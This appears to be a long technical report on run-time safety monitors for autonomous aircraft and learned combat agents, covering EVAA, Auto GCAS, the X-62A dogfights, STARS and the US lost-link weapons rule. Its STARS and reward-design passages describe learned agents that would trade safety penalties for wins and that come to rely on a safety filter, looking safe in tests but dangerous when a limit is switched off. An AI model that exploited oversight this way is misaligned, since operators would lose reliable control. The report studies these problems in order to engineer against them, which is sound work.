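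The Pentagon joined through a joint capability technology demonstration, which tries out fairly mature technology for military users. The demonstration became Resilient Autonomy. The partners wanted to show that an uncrewed aircraft could operate safely without a link to its pilot, and to give the FAA evidence for its certification rules.

### The parts of the system

The ASTM standard divides a run-time assurance system into five parts:

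- The complex function normally controls the aircraft. It may be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code nobody will release, or anything else that has not gone through the usual aviation checks.
- The input manager checks the data that the other safety parts will use.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with its limits.
- The recovery function produces a safe alternative command, such as a climb.
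- The switch passes on the command of either the complex function or a recovery function, but never both.

The standard's example is ground-collision avoidance on a crewed aircraft, where the complex function is the pilot. A licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness, so the pilot counts as unassured in the same sense as untested software.

The monitor uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and if it does, the whole system has failed. Recovery begins at the inner limit, which must leave enough room for the monitor to detect the problem, switch over and complete the manoeuvre.

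Engineers must also work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. For example, detecting an imminent collision at very low speed is no use if the aircraft is too slow to climb. The standard requires the designer to keep the aircraft within this coverage and provides no guarantees outside it.

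Testers benefit because the complex function can change without invalidating the proof. If the monitor and the recovery manoeuvre work for any command, engineers don't have to verify them again for each new version of the neural network. They still have to verify the monitor and manoeuvre thoroughly. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, states that if the complex function is critical to safety, the parts that bound it must meet the level of assurance that the function itself would have needed.

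### The Moral Compass

A single monitor covering every hazard could become as complex as the software it was meant to guard, so EVAA gives each hazard its own monitor. Skoog's diagram in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* includes eight monitors, including those for terrain, other aircraft, obstacles, weather, people and the edges of permitted airspace.

These monitors can issue conflicting commands. One may call for a left turn to avoid another aircraft when there is a mountain on the left. EVAA resolves such conflicts with a function its designers call the Moral Compass. As Skoog explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), each monitor uses a shared set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence of not getting control. The Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor that calculated the most severe consequence.

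NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* lists the software's priorities as human safety first, then avoiding property damage, then the mission. A drone that hits the ground usually causes a loss of property, while one that hits a crewed aircraft probably causes a loss of life. EVAA may therefore let a drone crash to avoid hitting a crewed aircraft.

This makes the drone less likely to survive but easier for the crew of the other aircraft to predict. They don't need to know how it plans its route or whether its mission matters, as long as they can rely on it to give way. The operator can also learn the order of priorities much more easily than the code. Eight monitors, each either triggered or not, have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, but a fixed ranking of the eight determines which monitor, if any, gets control in each.

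In EVAA, however, the ranking need not be fixed. The weights aren't built into the architecture, so a regulator could set different rules for a desert and a city, and the drone could switch between them as it crossed the boundary. That would be sensible, since a forced landing does more harm in a street than on a sand dune. But each set of rules would then be a mode, and an operator who mistakes the current mode may wrongly predict which way the drone will turn.

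### Results in flight and in the simulator

The first version of EVAA began flying on a small drone in May 2017. Engineers left the monitors unconnected to see how they would interact. Skoog's slides show control passing between the route-following software, the airspace monitor and the ground-avoidance monitor as the drone dealt with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle.

The Resilient Autonomy team planned to use the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically and then flies on wings, and divided the software into four builds. In the first, EVAA only read the sensors. In the second, a person threw a switch to start an avoidance manoeuvre, so engineers could measure how much space each one needed. The third added automatic avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, and the fourth was to add forced landings, route changes and monitors of the aircraft's own health.

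The Covid-19 pandemic began as the team was preparing to test the second build in flight, and NASA later reported that it had kept them from completing the flight tests. The team moved to simulators in their homes, running EVAA on the actual flight hardware while one person flew the simulated aircraft with a joystick. In simulation, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. It also chose forced-landing sites in rural and wilderness areas as well as or better than a human pilot could by eye, and the team inspected many of those sites on the ground.

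*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, a 2021 report on the project, adds that EVAA resolved several hazards at once in ways that could exceed human abilities. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulator, which includes only the winds, sensor faults and delays programmed into it. The F-16 system has a much stronger record because it has flown on hundreds of aircraft for years, though it deals with only one hazard.

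### When the monitor should take over

The basic calculation for avoiding the ground is short. Let v be the speed at which the aircraft is sinking, τ the delay before the recovery takes effect, and a the upward acceleration that the aircraft can then produce. It falls a distance vτ during the delay and another v²/2a while it stops sinking. The monitor should therefore start the recovery when

height ≤ vτ + v²/2a + margin.

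The second term has the same formula as the stopping distance of a braking car. Suppose the aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the recovery acceleration is 40 m/s². The aircraft descends 50 metres during the delay and another 125 before it stops sinking, so it needs 175 metres plus any margin. These figures are invented, but the acceleration is realistic. The F-16 system pulls up at 5 g, and gravity offsets 1 g, leaving about 39 m/s².

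If damage halves the acceleration to 20 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 250 metres and the total rises to 300 metres. A monitor that still waits until 175 metres will start the recovery too late, and the aircraft will hit the ground at about 71 m/s. A fixed limit is therefore safe only for the intact aircraft that engineers measured.

Halving an aircraft's maximum pull from 5 g to 2.5 g cuts its net upward acceleration by more than half, from 4 g to 1.5 g, because gravity stays the same. At the same sink rate, the aircraft then needs about 390 metres.

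One remedy is to recalculate the limit in flight. The ASTM standard allows limits that change, but notes that they may be imprecise and need an extra safety margin. If the software estimates that the damaged aircraft can manage 25 m/s², but the true figure could be as low as 20 m/s², it should use the lower figure and start at 300 metres instead of 250. Relying on an in-flight estimate brings back some of the difficulty of adaptive control. Testers can check the formula for the limit, but they also have to check whether the software will estimate the available acceleration correctly for new kinds of damage.

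### The barrier condition

The same idea works for limits other than height. Engineers define a safety function h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For the ground, leaving out the delay and the margin, it could be

h = height − v²/2a,

which is the height the aircraft would have left after a full recovery. The barrier condition then restricts how quickly this spare height may shrink:

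h′ ≥ −α(h).

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The aircraft may use up its spare height quickly when it is far from the limit, only slowly when it is near, and not at all when it is at the limit.

The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. The condition then says that h′ + kh is never negative, which means that h multiplied by eᵏᵗ never falls. It follows that

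h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵏᵗ.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. An aircraft that starts on the safe side therefore stays there as long as its commands meet the condition. The proof holds for any controller, because it doesn't depend on where the commands come from.

For the falling aircraft, let u be the upward acceleration that it produces at a given moment. Then h′ = −v(1 − u/a), and the condition becomes

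u ≥ a(1 − kh/v).

Take the same sink rate of 100 metres per second, with a = 40 and k = 0.5 per second:

| Spare height | Upward acceleration required |
|---|---|
| 200 m | none |
| 100 m | 20 m/s² |
| 0 m | 40 m/s² |

The filter begins to pull the aircraft up gently well before a full recovery is needed, whereas Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until the last moment and then takes over completely.

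Hobbs and colleagues point out that such guarantees are invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from its model. If damage limits the aircraft in the table to 20 m/s² but the software still uses 40, then at zero spare height even a full pull leaves h falling at 50 metres per second. No available command meets the condition, so the proof no longer applies. The condition guarantees safety only if the model is right, the sensors are accurate and the controls can always produce an acceptable command.

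Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a related method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments. Their system, Guardrails, continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and takes h from the smallest margin along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the turn:

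command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the limit, so the pilot's influence decreases gradually. Using this weight avoids calculating how h will change with each possible command, which would take too much computation for a model of a whole aircraft.

In September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights as pilots deliberately tried to break its limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and Guardrails prevented both. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command. The calculations treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind. According to Aerospace America, a 2025 phase paired Guardrails with an AI pilot in simulation, which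 is closer to the problem of setting limits on pilots trained by machine learning.

Blending is less abrupt than switching, but it could make it harder for pilots to tell whether they or the automation is in control. Pilots can learn that a switching system leaves them in control until a warning sounds. When control is blended, the same stick movement has less effect as the aircraft nears the limit, and a pilot who doesn't realize why may push harder.

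### Needless interventions

A monitor that acts too early interferes with the mission, because fighter pilots often need to fly low. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions last of their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

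To find out when an automatic recovery would come too early, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. If the system acts later than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance.

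This also limits how much damage a fixed margin can cover. At a sink rate of 100 metres per second, the 1.5-second allowance equals 150 metres of height. The damaged aircraft in the example above needed 125 metres more than the intact one, so a permanent margin of 125 metres would protect both without annoying pilots. But the extra height needed grows with the square of the sink rate (v²/80), while the allowance grows in proportion to it (1.5v). Above 120 metres per second, no fixed margin can protect the damaged aircraft without annoying pilots. The student's F-16 in 2016 was falling at an average of at least 270 metres per second. At that rate, halving the acceleration would add about 910 metres to the height needed, against an allowance of 405.

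Pilots can choose a smaller buffer for low-level flying or turn the system off. Both options made the system more acceptable, but each adds a mode that somebody has to remember.

Gradual responses can also help. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft by finding the centre line in camera images. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for instance by using only morning images, and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitors could order the aircraft to slow down as well as to halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft made fewer needless stops on the runway.

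None of this deals with an enemy who tries to trigger needless interventions. If a drone always turns away from approaching aircraft, an enemy could fly at it to push it off course or towards a gun. A military version would need different rules for hostile aircraft, and would have to recognise which aircraft were hostile, which Patriot twice failed to do.

### Bad data and broken parts

If a monitor has a wrong altitude reading, it can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system that causes Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

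The input manager is the main defence. It first discards impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. Then it checks whether the remaining values agree with one another and with the physics of flight. For example, an aircraft's heading can't change by 90 degrees in a tenth of a second. Using different kinds of sensor also helps. Cofer's monitors used satellite navigation when it was accurate, a conventional image-processing program when it wasn't, and inertial sensors if both were unavailable. Such checks are much better at catching a broken sensor than a skilful deception, because an enemy who shifts a false satellite position slowly enough may keep every value plausible.

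If Auto GCAS detects a failure in a subsystem it needs, it will not start a recovery. This rule is reasonable for an aircraft with an alert pilot, because a false recovery could kill someone who would otherwise have been fine. But the protection may then be lost when the aircraft is damaged, which is when a resilient system should be most useful. A drone without a link has no pilot to take over. Hook and Skoog therefore added a second switch to EVAA, intended to let the safety monitors keep working in an emergency even after their data has become less reliable.

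EVAA sends its recovery manoeuvres to the aircraft's existing autopilot, so an autopilot fault could also prevent a recovery even when the monitor makes the right decision. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the crash of a prototype drone wingman in April 2026 to a glitch in its newly designed autopilot. An independent path to the control surfaces would reduce this risk but add weight and more parts to verify.

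### Monitors that disagree

Ranking the monitors prevents a deadlock, but giving control to one can mean ignoring another. With a mountain on the left and an aircraft on the right, the best response may be to climb, but neither monitor would select that if each computed only the easiest escape from its own hazard. Skoog's diagram includes a step that rules out unworkable manoeuvres based on their consequences, which should help EVAA avoid both hazards.

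The drone's choice also depends on how the monitors calculate a consequence. Suppose hitting a crewed aircraft counts as 100 and losing the drone as 1. The drone has a 0.5% chance of hitting the aircraft if it climbs, and a 90% chance of hitting the ground if it doesn't. If the monitors report only how bad each outcome would be, avoiding the aircraft takes priority, 100 to 1, and the drone probably crashes. If they multiply by the probability, avoiding the ground takes priority, 0.9 to 0.5, and the drone climbs. Either rule is defensible, but an operator who doesn't know which one the software uses could confidently predict the wrong manoeuvre.

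If two figures are nearly equal, their order can also change from moment to moment, and control may then switch rapidly back and forth. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. A common remedy is to require a clear difference between the figures before control switches, or to finish one manoeuvre before starting another. Auto GCAS finishes its manoeuvre first, continuing the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

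Since leaving NASA, Skoog has led Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is developing a multi-monitor system with the military software company Shield AI. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) gives Shield AI's account. The system sits between Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, and the aircraft's flight controls. In June 2025 it flew on a Cessna 170 and issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind planned a path into simulated terrain on a remote-controlled aircraft, and the monitor intervened. In November, engineers combined ground avoidance with a monitor that keeps a safe distance from other aircraft, and tested the combination on a Bearhawk 5. Caught between traffic on the right and terrain, the aircraft turned left and climbed, avoiding both.

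That is the most direct flight evidence on conflicting monitors since EVAA's first tests, but it comes from a vendor that planned to offer the product to customers by mid-2026. Logan doesn't say how many times the engineers ran each test or how often the monitors intervened needlessly. The traffic monitor also relied on other aircraft broadcasting their positions, which enemy aircraft don't do and many friendly ones don't do in wartime. The company's next phase was to deal with aircraft that don't broadcast.

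### Aims that no simple limit captures

Run-time assurance depends on a limit that is easier to check than the behaviour it restricts. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are simpler than the learned component. They can for terrain, because a map, a position and a formula are enough.

Protecting a mission is harder than preventing a crash. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing filters focus on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions. A command can pass these checks and still make the mission impossible, for example by using too much fuel on a detour. The paper proposes a filter that also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. Software can calculate all of these, so the method extends somewhat beyond crash prevention.

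A monitor could keep an armed drone inside an agreed area, stop it attacking after a deadline or limit it to one shot, but this protection doesn't extend to choosing the right target. To check that a truck isn't an ambulance, the monitor would have to recognise ambulances at least as well as the drone's own software does, and it would then be just as hard to verify. Engineers could add a second recognition program and allow an attack only if both agree. That would prevent some mistakes, but two programs trained on similar pictures may both fail to recognise the same muddy ambulance.

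The right recovery is also less obvious when a monitor flags a target as doubtful. An aircraft about to hit the ground should climb, and pilots can learn to expect that. With a doubtful target, the drone might circle, return or refer the decision to its operator, but it can't reach the operator once the link is lost.

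## Learning software in fighter aircraft

A monitor that enforces fixed safety limits lets engineers change the software behind it without proving the whole aircraft safe again. DARPA and the US Air Force relied on such a monitor to test programs that had learned to dogfight on their own. Between December 2022 and September 2023, these programs flew a real fighter, the X-62A, while engineers altered them almost daily. That pace would have been reckless without the safety limits and a pilot in the cockpit. The frequent changes also make the results harder to interpret, because they come from different versions of the software.

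### Training in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives numerical rewards for good results. Training adjusts the agent's neural network so that it earns more. The aim is to find a policy π, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a command, with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

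Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent when to turn or climb. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programme's agents learned from "billions" of simulations rather than from pilots' reports of past engagements.

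In August 2020, the software that won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated matches. It had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, said the simulations had also left out rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added these rules before the live flights.

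A penalty in the reward discourages an action but doesn't forbid it. Suppose a win earns 100 points and overstressing the aircraft loses 10. The agent will then overstress it whenever doing so raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A larger penalty only makes this rarer, so a real aircraft also needs limits outside the agent.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

Engineers can program the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 that later carried Guardrails, to handle like other aircraft. Four developers flew agents on it in December 2022. A Lockheed Martin engineer explained that the agents send commands to the aircraft as if they were controlling its simulated model. This probably made moving from simulation to flight easier than on an ordinary fighter.

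In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" between the aircraft and the simulator, which he considered normal. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and AFRL's own programme for combat beyond visual range. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. They also used flight data to correct the agents and the models of the aircraft, and could fly an updated agent within hours.

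Correcting the simulator is one way to narrow the gap. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, a November 2026 paper, argues that agents keep more of what they learned if the simulation closely matches the real aircraft, sensors and weapons. Another way is to vary the simulation during training, so that the agent learns to cope with a range of aircraft and conditions that should include the real ones.

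In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin tried the second approach. They trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five were tested on the X-62A in about six flights against simulated missiles. Participants told Aerospace America that the skills had transferred. They did not aim to measure how often the agents escaped, because escape was impossible in some scenarios.

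The agents mostly made the manoeuvres that the pilots expected. But to turn left, one banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. This works because pushing hard enough reverses the direction of lift, so an aircraft banked right is pulled to the left. Pilots rarely turn this way, partly because people tolerate negative g badly. An agent has no such reason to avoid it unless its reward penalises negative g or its limits restrict it. The manoeuvre may be sensible for an uncrewed jet, but a pilot flying beside one could easily expect it to turn the other way.

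### The 2023 dogfights

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, two aircraft flying straight at each other from that distance would collide in about 1.1 seconds. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, and the aircraft needs more time to respond.

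Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent, but *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Automatic "safety trips" guarded against leaving the permitted flight envelope, colliding with the ground or another aircraft, and using weapons improperly. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in DARPA's video who said there were no violations of the training rules, which set safety and ethical standards for practice combat. Officials declined to say who won the dogfights.

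The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or about 4,800 per flight. Most accounts date the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, although Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 without a takeover, its true takeover rate could still be as high as about one flight in seven, by the rule of thumb used earlier for Patriot. A version that flew only three times without a takeover could still need one on up to 63% of flights.

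The tests therefore show that a team can fly learned software safely with strong protection around it. They provide much less evidence of how safe any particular agent would be without that protection. The test conditions were also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

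DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 fitted with a new kit, which lets the pilot switch between human and AI control without any change to the jet's core software. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft to test teams of agents in combat beyond visual range. These tests are meant to be harder than earlier ones because an agent has to act on incomplete sensor data about opponents it may never see.

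### Freezing an agent or letting it learn

An agent is frozen if its network no longer changes after training. Engineers can test the network and know that every aircraft carrying the agent will fly with the version they tested. Its behaviour may still vary with small differences in sensor readings, but the rule that produces the behaviour stays the same. A pilot can also learn how the agent tends to behave, including its oddities.

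Freezing an agent's learning makes it brittle, because it cannot adjust to conditions its training left out, such as a damaged wing, a heavier load or a new enemy tactic. Varying the simulation widens the range of conditions it can handle, but someone still has to choose that range. An enemy who discovers a weakness can exploit it until the next update.

An agent that keeps learning in service might overcome such problems, but the original tests become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that each update changes its behaviour in a random 1% of situations. After 100 updates, it has kept its original behaviour in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of situations. If two aircraft start with the same agent and learn separately, after 100 updates each, both will have kept the original behaviour in only about 13% of situations. In the other 87%, they may act differently. Real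 updates, unlike these random ones, would tend to affect the situations that the aircraft meets most often, which are also the ones its pilots know best.

Continued learning also gives an enemy a way to influence the aircraft. An opponent who repeatedly retreats when the agent makes a certain manoeuvre might teach it to rely on that manoeuvre, then prepare an ambush. An enemy can also exploit the habits of an agent that no longer learns, but cannot change them.

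As a compromise, engineers can collect flight data, retrain the agent on the ground, then freeze and test the new version before loading it, as the X-62A programmes did. Defense News (2024) reports that the ACE team sometimes uploaded adapted software while the jet was in flight, but replacing one version with another is different from an agent rewriting itself. If every aircraft receives the same version, their agents also stay identical.

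Shield AI, which supplied agents for the X-62A, advertises this kind of "fleet learning". Its co-founder Brandon Tseng told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements and that this is the worst it will ever be. The second claim does not follow from the first, because retraining can raise the average win rate while making the agent worse in some situations. If an old version wins 900 of 1,000 test engagements and a new one wins 950, the new one's 50 losses could all be in engagements that the old one won. A pilot who had learned to rely on the aircraft in those situations would be worse off.

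### STARS: a choice of frozen agents

The Air Force's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme combines learned control with safety limits and a flexible role for the operator. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes three years of work on a hypothetical mission in which one or more spacecraft inspect another at close range. The team trained the agents on the ground, then tested them in simulation, on laboratory drones that imitated satellites, and on the kinds of processor that spacecraft carry, but not in space.

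The agent proposes a thrust or rotation, and run-time assurance keeps the spacecraft within its limits. There are 14 of these, covering such things as collisions, temperature, battery charge and pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. Where NASA's EVAA gives control to one monitor at a time, the main STARS filter looks for a single command that satisfies many limits at once and differs as little as possible from what the agent proposed:

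minimise |u − uₚ|², subject to every limit in the filter.

Here uₚ is the proposed command and u is the command the spacecraft carries out. The filter changes only unsafe commands, and only as much as necessary, which makes the agent's influence on the final command easier to trace. Some limits, such as total fuel use, do not fit this method, so a simpler switching filter enforces them.

The operator chooses among several frozen agents, such as one that saves fuel and one that is more aggressive. The team had hoped to let the operator adjust the balance between goals within a single agent during the mission. An experimental version followed such preferences and used much less fuel than the ordinary agents, but the method was not mature enough for the operator's interface. Choosing among frozen agents is less flexible, but engineers can test each one beforehand.

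The operator can also change the limits, reorder their priorities or switch some off. If all 14 limits could be on or off independently, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, not counting changes to their values or order. The interface shows the path the spacecraft would take under each agent before the operator picks one, to make the result easier to foresee. A timeline is meant to show when and why a limit changed a command. Hobbs and colleagues left testing the interface with operators to future work, so it is unclear whether it would help people predict what the spacecraft will do.

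They also found that a safety filter can guide an agent towards safe behaviour during training, but that the agent comes to depend on the filter unless each intervention reduces its reward. The agent then enters risky situations and relies on the filter to correct it. Such an agent could appear safe in tests but become dangerous when an operator switches off a limit it depended on. Engineers would need to test each agent with its limits removed to detect this dependence.

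With researchers at Stanford, the team also tried to verify the network itself instead of relying on a filter. They proved that one docking agent, starting anywhere in a bounded region, would always reach the other spacecraft without hitting it too fast. Such a proof gives much stronger assurance than a record of successful trials. But the agent moved in only two dimensions and had few inputs and commands, and the method does not yet extend to systems as complex as a fighter.

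On the spacecraft processors, the agents and most of the filters took well under 2 milliseconds to produce a command, fast enough for an inspection. In the drone laboratory, the combined system stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. Hobbs and colleagues warn that agents trained in advance may fail outside their training conditions, so the team also studied agents that adapt in real time. In a test where one agent had to herd another towards a goal, the adaptive method did significantly better than a baseline. For the inspection mission, however, the team prepared frozen agents, with the filter to protect against the unexpected.

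### Who decides what on a Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside its fighters and take orders from their pilots. In June 2026 it awarded contracts to General Atomics and Anduril to build at least 150 by the end of the decade, and Aviation Week reports that it plans to have 1,000 overall. A CCA has no pilot aboard to disengage a faulty agent, so the division of authority matters more than it did on the X-62A.

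Control is divided into three layers. The pilot gives a broad order, mission software (sometimes called the AI pilot) decides how to carry it out, and separate flight software keeps the aircraft in the air and moves the control surfaces. This is roughly supervisory control on Endsley's scale.

In early October 2026, the Air Force had a pilot direct a CCA from a fighter in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes how the F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one of Anduril's YFQ-44As, whose software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In an earlier test, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone standing in for a CCA. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming*, the drone's software turned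 these commands into actions using mission logic, constraints and control laws that engineers had validated beforehand.

The rule for weapons is stricter. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Testers had first flown with inert weapons, then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out its operators' commands exactly. The U.S. Air Force emphasised that humans would still oversee weapon release.

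Kendall thought people could supervise AI in air combat, but that a pilot who tried to intervene would lose because the software reacts so much faster. His argument is more persuasive for a dogfight than for a long-range missile shot, where there may be time to ask the pilot. It suggests that the pilot's useful decisions come before the fast part of the fight, so it is especially important to predict how the software will respond to an order.

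### Interchangeable software

The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframe. It has chosen Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace to continue developing the software for the first batch of CCAs. Both airframes in that batch are meant to accept software from different companies. Common standards should make it easier for the Air Force to replace a poor product and avoid depending on one company. Using several kinds of software also makes it less likely that all the aircraft will share a single flaw, which was Feldman and colleagues' argument for using diverse models.

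Two airframes and mission software from three suppliers give six pairings. A new version from one supplier affects two of them, and a change to one airframe's flight software affects three. If two versions of every product were in service at once, each pairing would have four possible combinations, for a total of 24. The mission software is also a hidden mode for the pilot, because the same order to intercept an aircraft could send one CCA high and another low even though the two look identical from the cockpit. A label showing the software version would help only if the pilot knew what that version tends to do.

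In a June announcement quoted by TWZ, the Air Force promised "agile, easily updatable software". That description fits the X-62A's method of freezing, testing and replacing agents, but it does not rule out learning in service. It is also unclear how much of the CCAs' mission software is learned. Shield AI's Hivemind has flown the X-62A and, in November 2026, CCAs in formation, but such a product can combine learned agents with ordinary rules.

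It is hard to decide how much to retest after an update. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a new version fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A simulator can run that many overnight, but no air force can fly them for every update. Flights are better used to check the simulator, and part of that evidence carries over to the next version, but only where the new agent flies much as the old one did. An agent that learns a steep pushover may take the aircraft into conditions where nobody has compared the simulator with a real flight.

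The safety limits carry over to a new agent more easily, and an AFRL official said the X-62A's safety trips made quick updates possible. But Colonel James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military process for certifying learned software in flight-critical systems.

### The April 2026 crash

On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, in the CCA programme's first publicly reported crash. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The AI pilot was not involved. The autopilot uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements should produce the desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the controls move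 by the wrong amount.

The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the new autopilot had flown only about 43 times. The standard autopilot on the company's slower drones had flown almost 700,000 sorties. Even 43 perfect flights would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%, so testers could not have ruled out a fault of this kind from the flight record alone. Conventional software can therefore also behave in ways its makers do not expect, particularly when it is new.

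Flights resumed on 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force and a software change that technical authorities approved. The Air Force said it preferred to take such risks in testing rather than in operations. That is reasonable when the aircraft has no crew and flies over a desert, but a CCA in formation with an F-22 puts a pilot at risk.

Tests have since become larger. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that CCAs would join crewed aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the first CCAs are taking part in their largest evaluations so far. The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). With a fleet of that size,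 one bad update could reach hundreds of aircraft before any pilot noticed. Loading each new version on a few aircraft first would limit the damage, but pilots would then have to work with two versions at once.

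## The US rule on weapons that lose contact, and how they are tested

An armed drone that loses contact with its operator can't get permission to attack. If its software is allowed to look for targets on its own, the drone is still useful, but nobody knows for certain what it will hit. Otherwise, an enemy can protect its forces by jamming the drone before the operator has picked a target. The Pentagon's policy on this choice is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update.

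### The lost-link rule

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered lost communications in one sentence, which applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications failed or deteriorated, they were not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

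The drone described at the start of this report could respond to a lost link in four ways: return, loiter, attack the chosen target or search for a new one. The 2012 rule excluded only the search. For an operator who thought all four equally likely, this reduced the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.6 (log₂ 3). The reduction is small, but the excluded response was the one most likely to kill someone nobody had meant to attack. The drone could still finish an attack on a target its operator had already picked, as drones with terminal guidance do in Ukraine.

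How much resilience the rule took away therefore depended on when the link failed. Suppose a force launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts off 30 before their operators have picked targets and another 40 afterwards. The 30 are wasted, but the 40 can carry on. Operators could reduce the waste by picking targets earlier, but that would leave more time for the targets to move or for civilians to join them.

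The rule also allowed exceptions. It was a condition for approving a weapon through the ordinary procurement process, and a weapon that didn't meet it needed approval from three senior officials. In principle, they could have approved a weapon that chose new targets after losing contact.

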